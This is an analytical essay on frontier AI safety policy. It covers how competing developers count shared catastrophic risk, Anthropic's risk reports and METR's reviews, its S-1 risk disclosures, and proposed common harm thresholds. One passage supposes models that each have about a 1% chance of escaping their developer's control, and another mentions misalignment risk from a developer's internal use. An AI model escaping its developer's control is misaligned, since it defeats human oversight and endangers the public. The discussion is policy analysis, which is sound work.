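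Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects to an earlier Anthropic provision of the same kind. Mengesha thinks it is useful for a company to be open about how it would respond to a rival, but that lowering safeguards in response relaxes a commitment without reducing the danger. The companies can reply that a safeguard protects few people if attackers can simply use another model. That reply depends on the evidence that attackers would switch, and the company that wants to relax its safeguards judges that evidence itself.

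Anthropic's current policy makes it harder for the company to use such an argument without disclosing it. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on rivals' models to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

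The policy also makes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. But neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, or is too secretive for Anthropic to tell whether it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers could hold one another to a safe pace only if they saw quickly enough what their rivals were doing, and these promises have the same weakness.

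In April, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it remains free to be more careful than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company can therefore hold back without waiting for its rivals, but Anthropic's policy does not require this whenever a rival is careless.

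### Three models and a 3% risk

The argument from rivals' models depends on marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose three developers sell similar models, which together create a 3% chance that somebody will use one to cause a catastrophe. If one developer withdrew its model, nearly all the dangerous users would switch to the other two, and the chance would fall only to 2.9%.

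Each of the three developers can truthfully report that its model adds 0.1 percentage points. Their reports total 0.3 points, and none includes the remaining 2.7.

Each developer's arithmetic is correct. Each asked what would happen if it alone withdrew, and treated the other two models as fixed. Anthropic likewise describes marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". No developer can avoid the risk from the other two models on its own, but the three together could avoid the whole 3%.

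The gap can lead to bad decisions even if every developer counts the public's losses in full. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a single unprotected model would create a 2.5% risk of it, and a developer could spend $2 billion on safeguards that eliminate its model's contribution to that risk.

| Developers that already have safeguards | Risk before the next one adds them | Risk afterwards | Expected loss prevented | Worth $2 billion? |
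|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2.9% | $1 billion | No |
| One | 2.9% | 2.5% | $4 billion | Yes |
| Two | 2.5% | 0% | $25 billion | Yes |

The three developers could together prevent an expected loss of $30 billion by spending $6 billion on safeguards. But if a developer assumes its rivals will do nothing, it should not go first, because it would spend $2 billion to prevent $1 billion of harm. If it expects them to follow, going first is an excellent investment. It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to have safeguards, but also for none of them to.

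Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals often do follow. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but if he is right, the 0.1 points understate what a developer achieves by going first.

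Developers also shouldn't discount some dangers just because rivals have similar models. Suppose the 3% came from three models that each had about a 1% chance of escaping their developer's control, independently of the others. Withdrawing one would cut the total to about 2%, so the marginal risks in the three developers' reports would add up to nearly the full 3%. Rivals' models make a developer's own model matter less when a criminal can choose among them, but they don't make it less likely to escape.

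A report that followed Anthropic's policy would have to include more than the 0.1-point figure. The policy requires the company to assess the absolute risk that remains after its precautions, and to admit when that risk is significant even if its own marginal contribution is small. Readers would then see the 2.7 points, though still no one would be responsible for them.

### What Anthropic's August report counted

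Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. It rated none of the four dangers above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence.

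A risk rated in words, such as "low", is hard to compare with the cost of a precaution. If "low" means one chance in 1,000, a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion. If it means one in 100,000, the expected cost is $10 million. A $100 million safeguard that halved the risk would be worth buying in the first case and a waste in the second. Nobody has good data on how often such disasters happen, so a precise figure would be invented, but a range would at least let outsiders check whether a company's spending fits its beliefs.

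According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company considers some kinds of misalignment more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its own use of its models than through customers' use. If so, pausing a model's release while continuing to use it internally would leave much of that danger in place. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes the company's discussion of both absolute and marginal risk but objects that its core list of dangers omits cyberattacks.

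Outside reviewers have examined parts of these reports. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report for METR, using only the report itself, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

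METR had much more access when it examined the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was over a small difference. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version conceded the company might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's policy gives the example of an earlier trend that multiplied computing power and efficiency ninefold in a year. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year, while speeding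 it up 1.97 times would produce a gain of about 76-fold. The danger to the public would be much the same in either case.

The threshold matters because promises are attached to it, including outside review and the commitments that depend on competitors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

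The public cannot check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. Keeping the evidence secret may protect the public from a faster race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

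### What investors learn from the S-1

Before selling shares to the public, an American company files an S-1, in which it tells investors what could make the shares lose value. The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

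Anthropic's IPO filing mentions harm to the public, but mainly describes how that harm could hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation, a damaged reputation and uninsured losses. It warns that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warns that extra safety testing could weaken Anthropic's competitive position, so testing that protects the public may cost shareholders money.

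If an accident costs outsiders $400 million, and investigators can link only one such accident in four to the developer, the developer's legal bill averages $100 million per accident. An investor needs to know that figure, plus any lost business. A risk report written from the public's point of view should count the full $400 million. Both figures would be correct, and the $300 million difference is external harm.

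In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Anthropic's risk reports already disclose part of this information for catastrophes. They disclose much less about everyday harms to customers and outsiders, so the complaint is stronger for those harms.

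The difference between the documents is poor evidence that Anthropic cares only about its shareholders. Investors can sue over important omissions from an S-1, so lawyers include almost anything that might hurt the company, but they have no similar reason to describe losses it will never bear. A risk report also doesn't prove that the company acts on the public's losses, because it can describe them without paying for them. A decision that cost the company money would be better evidence, such as the November pause, if it lasts long enough for the company to lose customers.

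Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to make such decisions. They must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so an outsider who thought the directors had given too little weight to a catastrophe could not take them to court on that ground.

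### A common measure of harm

Companies that use different thresholds can all claim to have met their own. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that an outside auditor could check, while leaving any company free to be stricter. For misuse, they would measure expected harm. For each kind of attack, this is

*N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. They then adjust for how the developer releases the model, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose files are free to download.

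Suppose that without AI there would be 10,000 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success and causing $1 million of harm if it succeeds. The expected annual harm is $200 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises by $250 million to $450 million. If limiting the model to trusted customers cuts that increase to a fifth, AI adds $50 million. A threshold of $100 million in added harm, applied to every company, would then allow the restricted release but not the general one.

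Real figures are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI added 1% to that, the increase would be $5 billion, with a range of $1 billion to $10 billion. They chose many of their other numbers for illustration. They found too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. For automated research, they would measure the rate of AI progress, as Anthropic does.

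Mengesha proposes that companies disclose their plans as well as their thresholds. A public authority would describe possible crises, and developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would then do. Companies could post bonds and lose them if they didn't follow their plans. In the example of the three models, each developer could promise to add safeguards if the other two did, which would remove the reason not to go first.

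Anthropic prefers outside rules. Its policy states that third parties would probably be best at deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and limit the speed of development. The White House accord also calls for audits, but sets no common threshold for when they apply.

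The right way to count a shared risk depends on how the number will be used. If each of the three developers compared its own model with a world without AI, each would report 2.5%, and the reports would add up to 7.5%, more than the true 3%. Those reports are good enough if a regulator only wants to know which developers need safeguards, because all three do. But a regulator that charged each developer for a 2.5% chance of a $1 trillion loss would collect $75 billion for an expected loss of $30 billion. If it charged for marginal risk instead, it would collect only $3 billion. Charging each developer $10 billion would cover the expected loss exactly. That is also the average amount a model adds to the expected loss across the cases where it comes first, second or third.
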